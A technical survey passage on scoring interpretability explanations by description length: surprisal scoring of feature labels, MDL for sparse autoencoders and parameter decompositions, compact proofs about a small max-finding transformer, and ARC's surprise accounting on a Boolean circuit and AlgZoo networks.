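Surprisal scoring, another of the methods that Paulo and colleagues introduced, measures how far a label helps a language model predict a text. The receiver in this case has the label but not the text, whereas the receiver in the two-part code has the text but not the activations. Paulo and colleagues first used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For each text, they compared the model's loss after reading the label with its loss after reading a stock label, "Various unrelated sentences":

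information value = log p(text | label) − log p(text | stock label)

The label about American football positions should save bits on the sentence about Rob Gronkowski but not on the one about month names. The final score is the AUC from ranking the texts by these savings.

Surprisal scoring doesn't count the bits needed to state the label, and researchers couldn't simply subtract them from the final score, because that score is an AUC, which depends only on how the texts rank by bits saved. A label that saves one bit on every firing text and none on the others gets the same perfect score as a label that saves 50 bits on every firing text and none on the others.

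Predicting a text also differs from predicting where a feature fires in it. Across 600 features, surprisal had a rank correlation of 0.62 with detection but 0.20 with simulation. This fits the difference between the tasks, because surprisal and detection both depend largely on the text's topic.

Paulo and colleagues also propose an intervention score. They strengthen a feature while a model writes, then measure how much the resulting text reduces the number of bits a second model needs to predict the label. The score doesn't penalise length either. It could even favour longer labels, because each additional word that the text helps to predict increases the reduction.

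### No net-bit score for prose labels yet

No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to score prose labels by net bits. Gauderis and colleagues give the right sum, the bits in an explanation plus the bits needed to correct it, but their method only divides a model into parts, and they leave describing those parts to future work. Researchers studying SAEs count bits for activations and parameters, but not for the words people attach to features. The Alignment Research Center's surprise accounting does count the explanation's bits, but the center designed it for formal arguments about a network.

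Researchers outside interpretability already score formulas this way. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) uses a language model to propose equations for physical data and an MDL score to select among them. The score adds the bits needed to encode an equation's structure and constants to a measure of its errors, which uses a noise estimate from held-out data. Counting bits is easier for formulas than for prose because formulas have a fixed grammar and few symbols.

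*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) takes a simpler approach to prose descriptions of neurons by telling the judge not to prefer one just because it is longer or more detailed. This may reduce a bias towards long labels, but it doesn't penalize the extra words.

Researchers could probably compute net bits with existing tools. Paulo and colleagues note that the scorer's token probabilities can show how certain it is in detection and fuzzing. Researchers could calculate the correction bits from those probabilities after checking them against real firing rates. The scores would also need to reflect how rarely features fire in ordinary text. Suppose a scorer using a label catches 90% of firings and wrongly flags 1% of other cases. On a test set where half of the cases fire, the label removes 72% of the bits. If the feature fires on 0.1% of cases, the same label removes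 only 48%, because most of the cases the scorer flags are then false alarms.

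## Description length of activations and parameters

Researchers can also count bits when they divide a network into parts, before labelling those parts. The message then uses numbers instead of words to specify what the parts are, which are active on an input, and how strongly. Fewer bits should mean less for a reader to look at, whether or not anyone can name the parts.

### Bits per token for a sparse autoencoder

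*Interpretability as Compression*, by Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey, applies the two-part code to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once and then, for each token, a list of the active features and their activations. The receiver runs the decoder to rebuild the network's activations. Over many tokens the decoder adds almost nothing to the average, so the number of bits per token is at most about

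L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where L0 is the number of features active at the token, D is the number of features in the SAE's dictionary, and B is the number of bits used for each activation. Each active feature takes log₂ D bits to identify and B bits for its strength. Lowering L0 shortens the list, but the SAE then usually needs a larger dictionary to stay equally accurate, which makes every entry in the list longer.

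The paper compares three ways of sending GPT-2's activations at one layer. The first uses an SAE with 25,000 features, with 65 active at a time. The second sends all 768 activations directly. The third uses a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the number of dictionary entries, D, is 50,257¹²⁸, and log₂ D is about 1,999.

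| Code | Calculation | Bits per token | Published figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible input | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 | 13,993 |

The last published figure doesn't follow from the formula. When a reader got 1,999 bits and asked about the difference, the researchers explained that they had multiplied by the 7 bits for the activation instead of adding them. They also pointed out that 1,999 is still more than 1,405. The SAE still ranks first after the correction, but the enormous dictionary moves ahead of the raw activations.

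That is little evidence for the enormous dictionary, because the formula leaves out the decoder. Leaving it out is reasonable for the SAE, whose decoder has 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. The SAE saves that many bits relative to the raw activations within about 34,000 tokens. A dictionary with roughly 10⁶⁰² entries would never save as many bits as its decoder takes up.

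A more serious problem is that the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing apart from rounding. The researchers call the comparison "slightly unfair" for this reason, which may be an understatement. If the sender of the raw activations could also lose 7% of the variance, a standard result in information theory limits the bits needed to

768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1,473 per token

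as long as the sender encodes many tokens together. The SAE's figure is too high as well, because it includes bits for the order of the list, which the receiver doesn't need. Choosing 65 features out of 25,000 in no particular order takes about 647 bits instead of 950, which lowers the SAE's total to about 1,102. Both numbers are upper bounds, so they can't settle which code is shorter, but the SAE's lead is probably much smaller than the published figures suggest.

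### Strokes in handwritten digits

The paper's own procedure for choosing an SAE avoids this problem by holding accuracy fixed:

1. Set the largest acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsities that stay within it.
3. Round the activations as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. For each feature, compute the entropy of the rounded activations, which is the average number of bits needed to send them when common values get short codes.
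5. Add up the entropies and choose the SAE with the lowest total.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey call the SAE that this procedure selects an MDL-SAE. They tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using about 5 bits for each nonzero activation.

| SAE | Main use of the bits | What the features look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small dictionary, many active features | Activation strengths | Dots and small fragments of digits |
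| Lowest total | Divided between the two | Longer strokes that several digits share |
| Large dictionary, few active features | Identifying the active features | Nearly whole digits, much like single training images |

Choosing by sparsity alone would favour the large dictionary, whose features are close to memorised images. Strokes seem to be much better features, since a person would probably describe a handwritten 7 as two lines. The total description length also began to rise at about the dictionary size where some features stopped being used, although the researchers did not test this systematically.

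This is encouraging but limited evidence that fewer bits make an SAE easier to interpret. The researchers judged the features by looking at samples and didn't measure whether people could use the features to predict anything. The SAEs also reconstructed images rather than the activations of a network trained on them.

### Features that make sense separately

Optimizing only for compression could produce codes that nobody can read. An autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder might use fewer bits than an ordinary SAE by letting the meaning of each feature depend on the others. But 25,000 features form more than 312 million pairs, so a reader could not learn how every pair interacts.

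*Interpretability as Compression* therefore adds a requirement called independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of active features z, then

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

A reader who understands each feature separately should understand them together. Activations are combined by ordinary vector addition, and words are combined roughly by stringing the labels together, as in the paper's example of a "big blue bouncy ball".

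A decoder that only adds up feature directions automatically meets the requirement for activations. The words that label those features may not meet it, because their meanings don't always add. A blue ball is a ball, but a fake diamond isn't a diamond. The network's later layers determine whether two features combine like "blue" and "ball" or like "fake" and "diamond", and the decoder doesn't describe those layers.

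Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the conciseness of an SAE explanation by the same count of bits, even when people eventually read the explanation in English. A feature with a three-word label therefore contributes as much as one with a thirty-word label if their activations have the same distribution.

### When a feature should split

Independent additivity also determines how to count bits, because the sender has to encode each feature separately and add up the results. That gives a definite answer in the case of the two yes-or-no features, A and B, which an SAE can replace with three features that never overlap. If A is active at a share p_A of tokens, B at p_B and both at q, the bits per token are

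two features: H(p_A) + H(p_B)

three features: H(p_A − q) + H(p_B − q) + H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Suppose A and B are each active at 10% of tokens.

| Tokens with both A and B | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
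| 2.5% | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Using three features always gives a lower L0 than using two, but in this example it takes fewer bits only if A and B occur together on at least about 2.5% of tokens. At 1%, A and B are independent, and a separate feature for their combination wastes bits. The paper suggests that counting bits could prevent cases such as an SAE with dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

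The difference in bits comes entirely from encoding the features separately. In the last row, a joint code for the four combinations would take 0.848 bits with either set of features, since both sets carry the same information. So the rule favours the set that loses the least information when people read its features one at a time.

Description length does not depend on whether "A and B" is a concept anyone would recognise. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* examines this problem, using L0 as the rate and reconstruction error as the distortion. Suppose an SAE has room for only one feature, and A and B each occur at 10% of tokens and together at 8%. A feature for A is active at 10% of tokens and misses B at 10%. A feature for "A and B" is active at 8% and misses A alone at 2% and B alone at another 2%, so it is sparser and misses less.

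The paper proves that requiring features to match single concepts can never improve the best combination of rate and distortion. Under further assumptions, such as that different concepts have perpendicular directions, it also proves that the requirement makes the combination worse whenever the best unrestricted SAE mixes concepts. If that carries over to language models, the SAE with the shortest code will sometimes be harder to read than one with a slightly longer code.

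Hierarchies are another case where a sparser representation can take more bits. An SAE can represent birds and other animals with one feature for "bird" and one for "animal, but not a bird". The sender could instead transmit "animal" and then, only if it is active, whether the animal is a bird. *Interpretability as Compression* shows that this always takes fewer bits, although L0 is higher because both features are active on birds. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15 while the bits fall from 0.573 to 0.569 per token.

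A saving of less than 1% is a weak reason to prefer the hierarchy. Its shorter labels may be a better reason, since "animal" is shorter than "animal, but not a bird". Current training methods, however, work against the hierarchy. Two common ways of enforcing sparsity on each input are to penalise total activation and to cap the number of active features. *C2R* (2026) analyses a pair of features and proves that both methods strictly favour splitting when reconstruction is equally good. They also favour absorption, in which a general feature such as "animal" stops firing wherever a more specific one such as "bird" does.

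### Blocks of directions

Splitting can also happen because a concept varies continuously. In the image classifier InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE features respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single directions with blocks of several directions and found that one block covered curves of every orientation. The position within the block indicated which way the curve faced.

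They then compared blocks with ordinary SAE features on the vision model DINOv3, using a count of bits that avoids the flaw in the GPT-2 comparison. For each activation, they added the bits needed to

- identify the active blocks,
- give the position within each block,
- correct the remaining error down to a fixed tolerance, and
- send the dictionary, divided by the number of tokens that use it.

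To set the tolerance, they degraded the activations and checked how well the model still performed. Losing about 20% of the variance had almost no effect on classifying or segmenting images, but estimating depth could tolerate losing only about 10%. At the 20% tolerance, blocks took fewer bits than ordinary features at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. Blocks with two to four directions took the fewest bits in total. Blocks with 16 directions used only about three of them on average.

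Most of the saving comes from specifying which components are active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE that used the same directions as separate features would have to choose 30 out of 30,000, which takes about 338 bits. The gap would be smaller if the SAE needed fewer than 30 active features.

A block is also harder to label than a single direction, because the label must describe both the concept and how it varies. Fel and colleagues mostly show the variation by colouring images according to position within the block. They count the bits for that position but not the words or pictures needed to explain it, so using blocks could shorten the code but require longer labels.

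### Dividing up the parameters

A network's parameters carry out its computation, and its activations are the results. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore decomposed the parameters rather than the activations, using a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD looks for components that add up to the original parameters, where each input needs as few components as possible and each component is as simple as possible. They measured simplicity by rank. A rank-one weight matrix responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output, and a matrix of higher rank combines several such pairs.

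The ideal version of APD minimises the number of bits needed to describe the components used on each input:

sum over the active components of (log₂ C + α × rank)

where C is the number of components and α is the number of bits for each unit of rank. If two rank-one components are always active together, they take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits separately but only log₂ C + 2α as one component of rank two. If they seldom coincide, merging them usually adds α bits for a part that the input doesn't need. With α at zero, the shortest description is a single component containing the whole network. With a very large α, every component has rank one. Researchers therefore have to decide how finely to divide the network before they can find the shortest description of it.

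Ranks and counts change in jumps, so ordinary training can't minimise this sum directly. APD instead uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the most important ones, trains them to reproduce the network's output, and replaces rank with a smooth penalty.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks where they knew the right answer. One network compressed 40 inputs into 10 dimensions, and APD found components pointing in almost exactly the right directions (cosine similarity 0.996), though about 6.5% too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, but some components also carried part of a second function, and this happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers. Braun and colleagues also report that the method takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings.

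### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues developed a successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces are necessary at each token. Removing the other pieces, partly or completely and in any combination, should then leave the output unchanged. During training, VPD tests both random combinations and combinations that an optimiser selects to damage the output most.

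Without this test, a useless decomposition could look perfect. For each training input, researchers could invent a separate component that produces the right output, then add one more to make the components sum to the original parameters. Each input would need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table with no information about how the network works. The GPT-2 dictionary with one entry per possible input has the same problem.

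VPD also discourages pieces that serve several unrelated purposes, with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece is needed. A piece needed 64 times in a batch gets a penalty of 64 × log₂ 65, or about 385, while two pieces needed 32 times each get about 323 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm in terms of the bits needed to store a piece. Rounding its numbers does more damage if the model uses it often, so frequently used pieces have to be stored more precisely.

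The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when different sets of pieces are kept. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of original training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
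| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model that keeps only the roughly 205 necessary pieces performs about as well as the original did 12% of the way through training. A stricter cut-off makes the description shorter and the predictions worse. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version could produce a range of descriptions of the same network, from short and simplified to detailed enough to recover its full performance.

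The pieces labelled unnecessary are not always safe to remove. The researchers measured how far an optimiser could push the model's predictions from the originals by removing only these pieces. The divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 40 after 320. The researchers don't think full robustness would be desirable, because an optimiser can add up many tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they expect a better decomposition could be much more robust.

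Transcoders replace a network's layers with sparse approximations. VPD had lower loss than transcoders at the same sparsity when each method used its standard training objective, but it no longer had a consistent lead when both used the same objective.

The length of a description with 205 pieces depends on what the reader already has. If the reader has the full set of pieces, listing the necessary ones takes at most about 1,440 bits per token. If the reader has none, the description must include the pieces themselves. Each piece contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so describing one token takes more than 300,000 numbers.

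Bushnaq and colleagues include both readers in their method for grouping pieces into larger components. Its score adds the bits for listing the active groups to α times their total rank. Suppose two rank-one pieces are needed equally often, and c is the probability that one is needed when the other is. Merging them lowers the score if

α < c / (1 − c) × ½ log₂ k

where k is the number of groups. With 10,000 groups, the limit is about 6.6 for pieces that coincide half the time and about 60 for pieces that coincide 90% of the time. The researchers didn't tune α carefully and seldom used the groups, since they found most individual pieces interpretable without them.

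### From parameters to computation

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short account of the computation, and they call the description length of the parameters "merely a proxy" for it. A list of the necessary pieces doesn't explain how they work together. Two pieces may feed the same neuron, and its output may depend on whether their sum passes a threshold, so a reader has to consider them together. A set of 205 pieces contains 20,910 pairs. Preliminary tests by Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the interactions are simpler than in the worst case, but the team has not yet explained them in full.

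Rank is an imperfect measure even for a single piece, because a rank-one matrix can be part of two unrelated computations. The penalty on frequently used pieces addresses that failure. Bushnaq and colleagues say there may be other failures, and that they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

### Is description length well defined?

Sharkey, who worked on MDL-SAEs and both parameter methods, had set out the broader programme in a research agenda in 2024. It separates the mathematical description of a network, which divides it into parts, from the semantic description, which labels them. One critic of the agenda doubted that "description length of an explanation" had a clear meaning, and tried three definitions:

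- The length of the shortest program that reproduces the network's behaviour on a dataset. SAEs would be unlikely to compete with such a program.
- The number of parameters in a fixed set of linear maps. An SAE adds parameters to the network, so it would make the description longer.
- The number of connections in a circuit that approximates the network on the dataset. The critic thought this the most promising definition for SAEs, but saw no clear reason why they would do better than the original network.

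The critic also noted that a very large SAE could have one active feature per input, which would make the description short but unhelpful, and that training a smaller network would shorten the description too.

Sharkey replied that the object to describe is the network together with a dataset. An SAE makes the description of the network alone longer, but it can shorten the record of what the network does across many inputs, because the same features recur. If each input had its own feature, that record would grow in proportion to the dataset. A smaller network that performed equally well would presumably do much the same computation, packed more tightly, so its record would be about as long.

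This answers the objections about very large SAEs and smaller networks, but not the request for a definition. Sharkey agreed he had no formal definition, and said he should have written "description" instead of "explanation", because an explanation also needs the semantic part. The critic still thought too much depended on what counts as a part and when it counts as active.

The later work supports both of them. MDL-SAEs, blocks and VPD each come with a precise count of bits, and on MNIST the count picked out sensible features. But each count depends on its own parts and settings, such as α or the error tolerance, so it can rank decompositions of one kind but doesn't show that any of them is the shortest explanation of the network. Another participant in the discussion proposed defining an explanation as a formal proof about the network's behaviour, since anyone can count a proof's length.

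## Proof length and surprise accounting

Researchers have written formal proofs about very small networks, and each proof has a definite length. Such a proof explains why a whole network has some property, such as high accuracy, whereas a label describes only the inputs on which one component fires.

### Proofs about a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with a single attention head. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. Gross and colleagues then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy. Such a proof is almost entirely a record of a calculation on the network's weights, so they measured its length in arithmetic operations.

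The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and gives the exact accuracy. The trivial proof requires no calculation and establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The table shows some of the proofs between these extremes, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.07 billion |
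| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,384 |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,192 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 4.2 million | 67.5% | 4,096 |
| Sub-cubic, cruder bounds on sums | 2.1 million | 34.9% | 8,192 |
| Trivial | None | 0% | |

(The operations and dimensions are rounded to powers of two. "Cubic" means that the cost grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64.)

Unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs one number for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ in total.

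### Why understanding shortens a proof

The shorter proofs rely on knowing how the network finds the largest number. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. The order in which the numbers appear hardly matters.

Because the head takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that the network is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (12, 40, 7, 25), the simpler inputs include (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25). There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, ways to choose the three numbers, and the cubic proof assumes the worst order for each choice. This proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees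 is less than five percentage points lower.

A sub-cubic proof can't go through every choice of three numbers. It considers two at a time and assumes the worst about the third, which can lose a lot of accuracy. In an invented example, the margin by which the right answer wins is f + g, and both parts depend on the same number y:

| y | f | g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 9 to 11 |
| 1 | 10 | −1 to 1 |

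The margin is always at least 9, but a proof that takes the worst cases of f and g separately gives a bound of 0 − 1 = −1, which guarantees nothing. Someone who knows that g depends mostly on y can add the average of g for each y to f. This sum is always 10, and the worst case of the remainder is −1, so the bound is 9. In the real networks, this method raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. The researchers could tell where to apply it because they knew which parts of the network barely varied.

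Better understanding doesn't always shorten a proof. Simplifying the attention calculation halves the number of unexplained dimensions but roughly doubles the number of operations, at least in networks this small. Still, the part of the proof that Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten, the copying step, was also the part they understood least.

They also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a better bound when the proof stays the same length. Some of their proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, the size of each number. The bounds tended to be higher for networks in which this was closer to true. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, how close it was to true accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations found by other methods, since the bound reflects accuracy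 and the proof's length reflects simplicity.

### How unexplained interactions loosen the bound

A proof has to allow for every way in which the unexplained parts of a network could combine, including ways that never occur. If 100 small errors each have size 1 and random signs, their sum is typically about 10. Without information about the signs, a proof can guarantee only that the sum is at most 100.

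One part of the transformer carries the last number straight to the output and has almost no effect on the answer. When Gross and colleagues simplified this part and put a crude bound on the remainder, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%. A sharper bound on the same remainder brought it back to 63%. The networks were the same, so the difference came entirely from what each proof could rule out.

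Errors also multiply from one step to the next. Attention depends on a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole product has a small error. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that errors in a network often don't build up for any short, readable reason. If so, longer proofs may be the only way to get tight bounds on large networks.

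### A proof built from crosscoder features

Gross and colleagues wrote their proof strategies by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from features instead. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. Because the features are shared, the proof can follow them through the network and bound how far the real activations drift from the rebuilt ones:

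error at a layer ≤ K × (error at the previous layer) + new error at this layer

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 1, the bound grows from 1 to 3, 7 and 15 over four layers.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. The proof approximates each neuron by the feature with the largest effect on it, so the effects of the other features count as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the largest feature supplied on average only 30% of the combined strength of all features at a neuron.

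The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on everything except the largest feature. The largest feature's share rose to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. In the model's middle layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. A stronger penalty roughly halved the full reconstruction's quality in that layer.

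A proof that needs only one feature per neuron is much shorter, but its bounds are informative only for single layers and still guarantee nothing about the whole model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also cites work on networks trained on a group theory problem, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. That agrees with the transformer results, but the group theory networks are small too.

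### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton argues that the difficulty is proving a lack of structure, such as showing that small errors don't combine into a large one. A heuristic explanation assumes a lack of structure unless someone points out structure, and gives a best guess instead of a guarantee.

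Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, each digit seems equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, so the best guess for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Learning that the first digit is 5 changes the guess to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Once all 20 digits are known, the guess equals the true sum, 78. Without calculating any digits, one can prove only that the sum lies between 0 and 180.

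ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the transformer that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But a heuristic explanation can be wrong if the network has structure that nobody has noticed.

### Surprise accounting on a Boolean circuit

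Proof length and tightness of bound have different units, so they can't be added. Surprise accounting scores a heuristic explanation in bits, much as the two-part code scores a label:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits, as in that code. The surprise of the explanation covers everything that must be true of the network for the explanation to work. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation.

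Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with two halves. Each half is a tree of seven AND or OR gates that reduces the same eight inputs to one output, and a final OR gate combines the two outputs. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

With no explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying an OR rather than an AND takes one bit, and 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits of surprise remain.

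The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each of the 15 connections in the top half is paired with one in the bottom half. In the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate, while in the other seven pairs, both or neither do. Checking this takes 15 bits. The paired values next to the inputs are then always opposite, so their correlation is −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation halves at each layer, because two different gates preserve it and two identical gates remove it. It is −0.125 at the final gate, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

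The AND and OR gates aren't random either. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Checking the seven pairs takes seven bits. The bottom half is now the negation of the top half, just as "not a, or not b" is the negation of "a and b". Either a statement or its negation is always true, so the final OR gate must output TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Chance of TRUE | Bits that remain | Total |
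| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves 15.08, so it is almost useless by itself and becomes useful only when the pattern of AND and OR gates completes the explanation. The reverse order would look even worse, because the pattern of AND and OR gates would take seven bits to describe and save nothing without the pattern of NOT gates. A search that kept only additions with a clear immediate benefit would therefore stop at 107.25 bits and miss the 23-bit explanation.

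Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, negating a copy of it and joining the two with an OR gate. Fixing the other gates to match took 23 bits of choices, which equals the explanation's total surprise. When the two numbers are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

### How it differs from minimum description length

When a reader asked how surprise accounting differed from minimum description length (MDL), Hilton replied that the basic idea was the same but the problems were different. In MDL, the task is to choose a model for a dataset. For a dataset of the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, that model would be a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the task is to explain why the given circuit, with all its gates, behaves as it does.

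The difference matters when researchers know a network's behaviour only from samples. Suppose a network has never done something dangerous in a million tests. A simpler model that never does it would fit those tests, but would not show what the real network does elsewhere. Hilton suggests finding the explanation with the least surprise for the observed rate, then using it to estimate the true rate. For the circuit, the 23-bit explanation would probably also be the best explanation of the weaker observation that at least 99% of outputs are TRUE, and it implies that all of them are.

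### When a lookup table is good enough

A network that has memorised facts may have no better explanation than a list of them. By ARC's test, the list is the best explanation if no other has lower total surprise. Suppose a network correctly answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A table of the stored answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is 1,000 bits. If the answers were coin flips, probably no explanation would do noticeably better. If the network instead used a rule that took 50 bits to state and had 20 exceptions, listing the exceptions would take about 138 bits, for a total of about 188 bits. The table would still be accurate, but it would be a poor explanation because it missed the rule.

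Deciding which facts belong in the table can be hard. A former ARC researcher gives the example of a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason for this comes from the world rather than the network, so the explanation has to accept it as a fact about the training data. But accepting "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way would leave out what safety researchers want explained. In 2026, ARC proposed taking simple facts about the data as given and explaining all of the network's computation. It has not yet tested this on networks trained on real data.

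### The choice of reference class

Another reader asked why noticing the OR gate counted as only one bit. The answer depends on the reference class, the set of circuits from which this one is assumed to come. Hilton assumes that every two-input gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and that every connection is equally likely to have or lack a NOT gate. If each of the 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, the same observation would count as four bits.

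A different reference class can also change whether part of an explanation is worth including. Suppose each connection had only a one-in-four chance of a NOT gate. The chance that exactly one of two counterparts has one is then 3/8, and the chance that they match is 5/8. The pattern of NOT gates would cost

8 × log₂(8/3) + 7 × log₂(8/5) ≈ 16.1 bits

It would still save only about 15 bits, so the total would rise by about one bit instead of falling slightly. The complete explanation would remain far better than the others, but in a less clear-cut case the choice of reference class could affect which explanation has the lowest total.

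Hilton called the choice somewhat arbitrary and the problem unresolved. The choice resembles that of a code in MDL, but it may be harder to settle because ARC wants to combine explanations that use different reference classes. Christiano and colleagues looked for general rules that would limit how a heuristic estimator should behave. Their main principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could correct any errors it predicted. They found this hard to put into practice. An estimator might satisfy one version just by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. Another version requires the errors to average out over a known set of problems. For one such set, they proved that computing a suitable estimate of a simple form is #P-hard, which almost certainly makes it impractical for large problems.

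### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

A trained network is a harder test than the circuit because nobody designed it to have a neat explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has studied three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive. The coefficients take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, they have to be almost equal. The explanation checks the following:

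| Check | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Whether the coefficients agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC defines full understanding as a total no larger than the number of bits of optimisation training used to select the network. ARC thinks this explanation qualifies because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal for the network to work. That is plausible, but ARC did not measure how much optimisation training used.

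The next network has 32 parameters and 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and thinks it "more-or-less" understands the result. Checking regions one by one produces a kind of lookup table, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In much deeper networks, the table would contain far more bits than the weights, so it could not count as full understanding.

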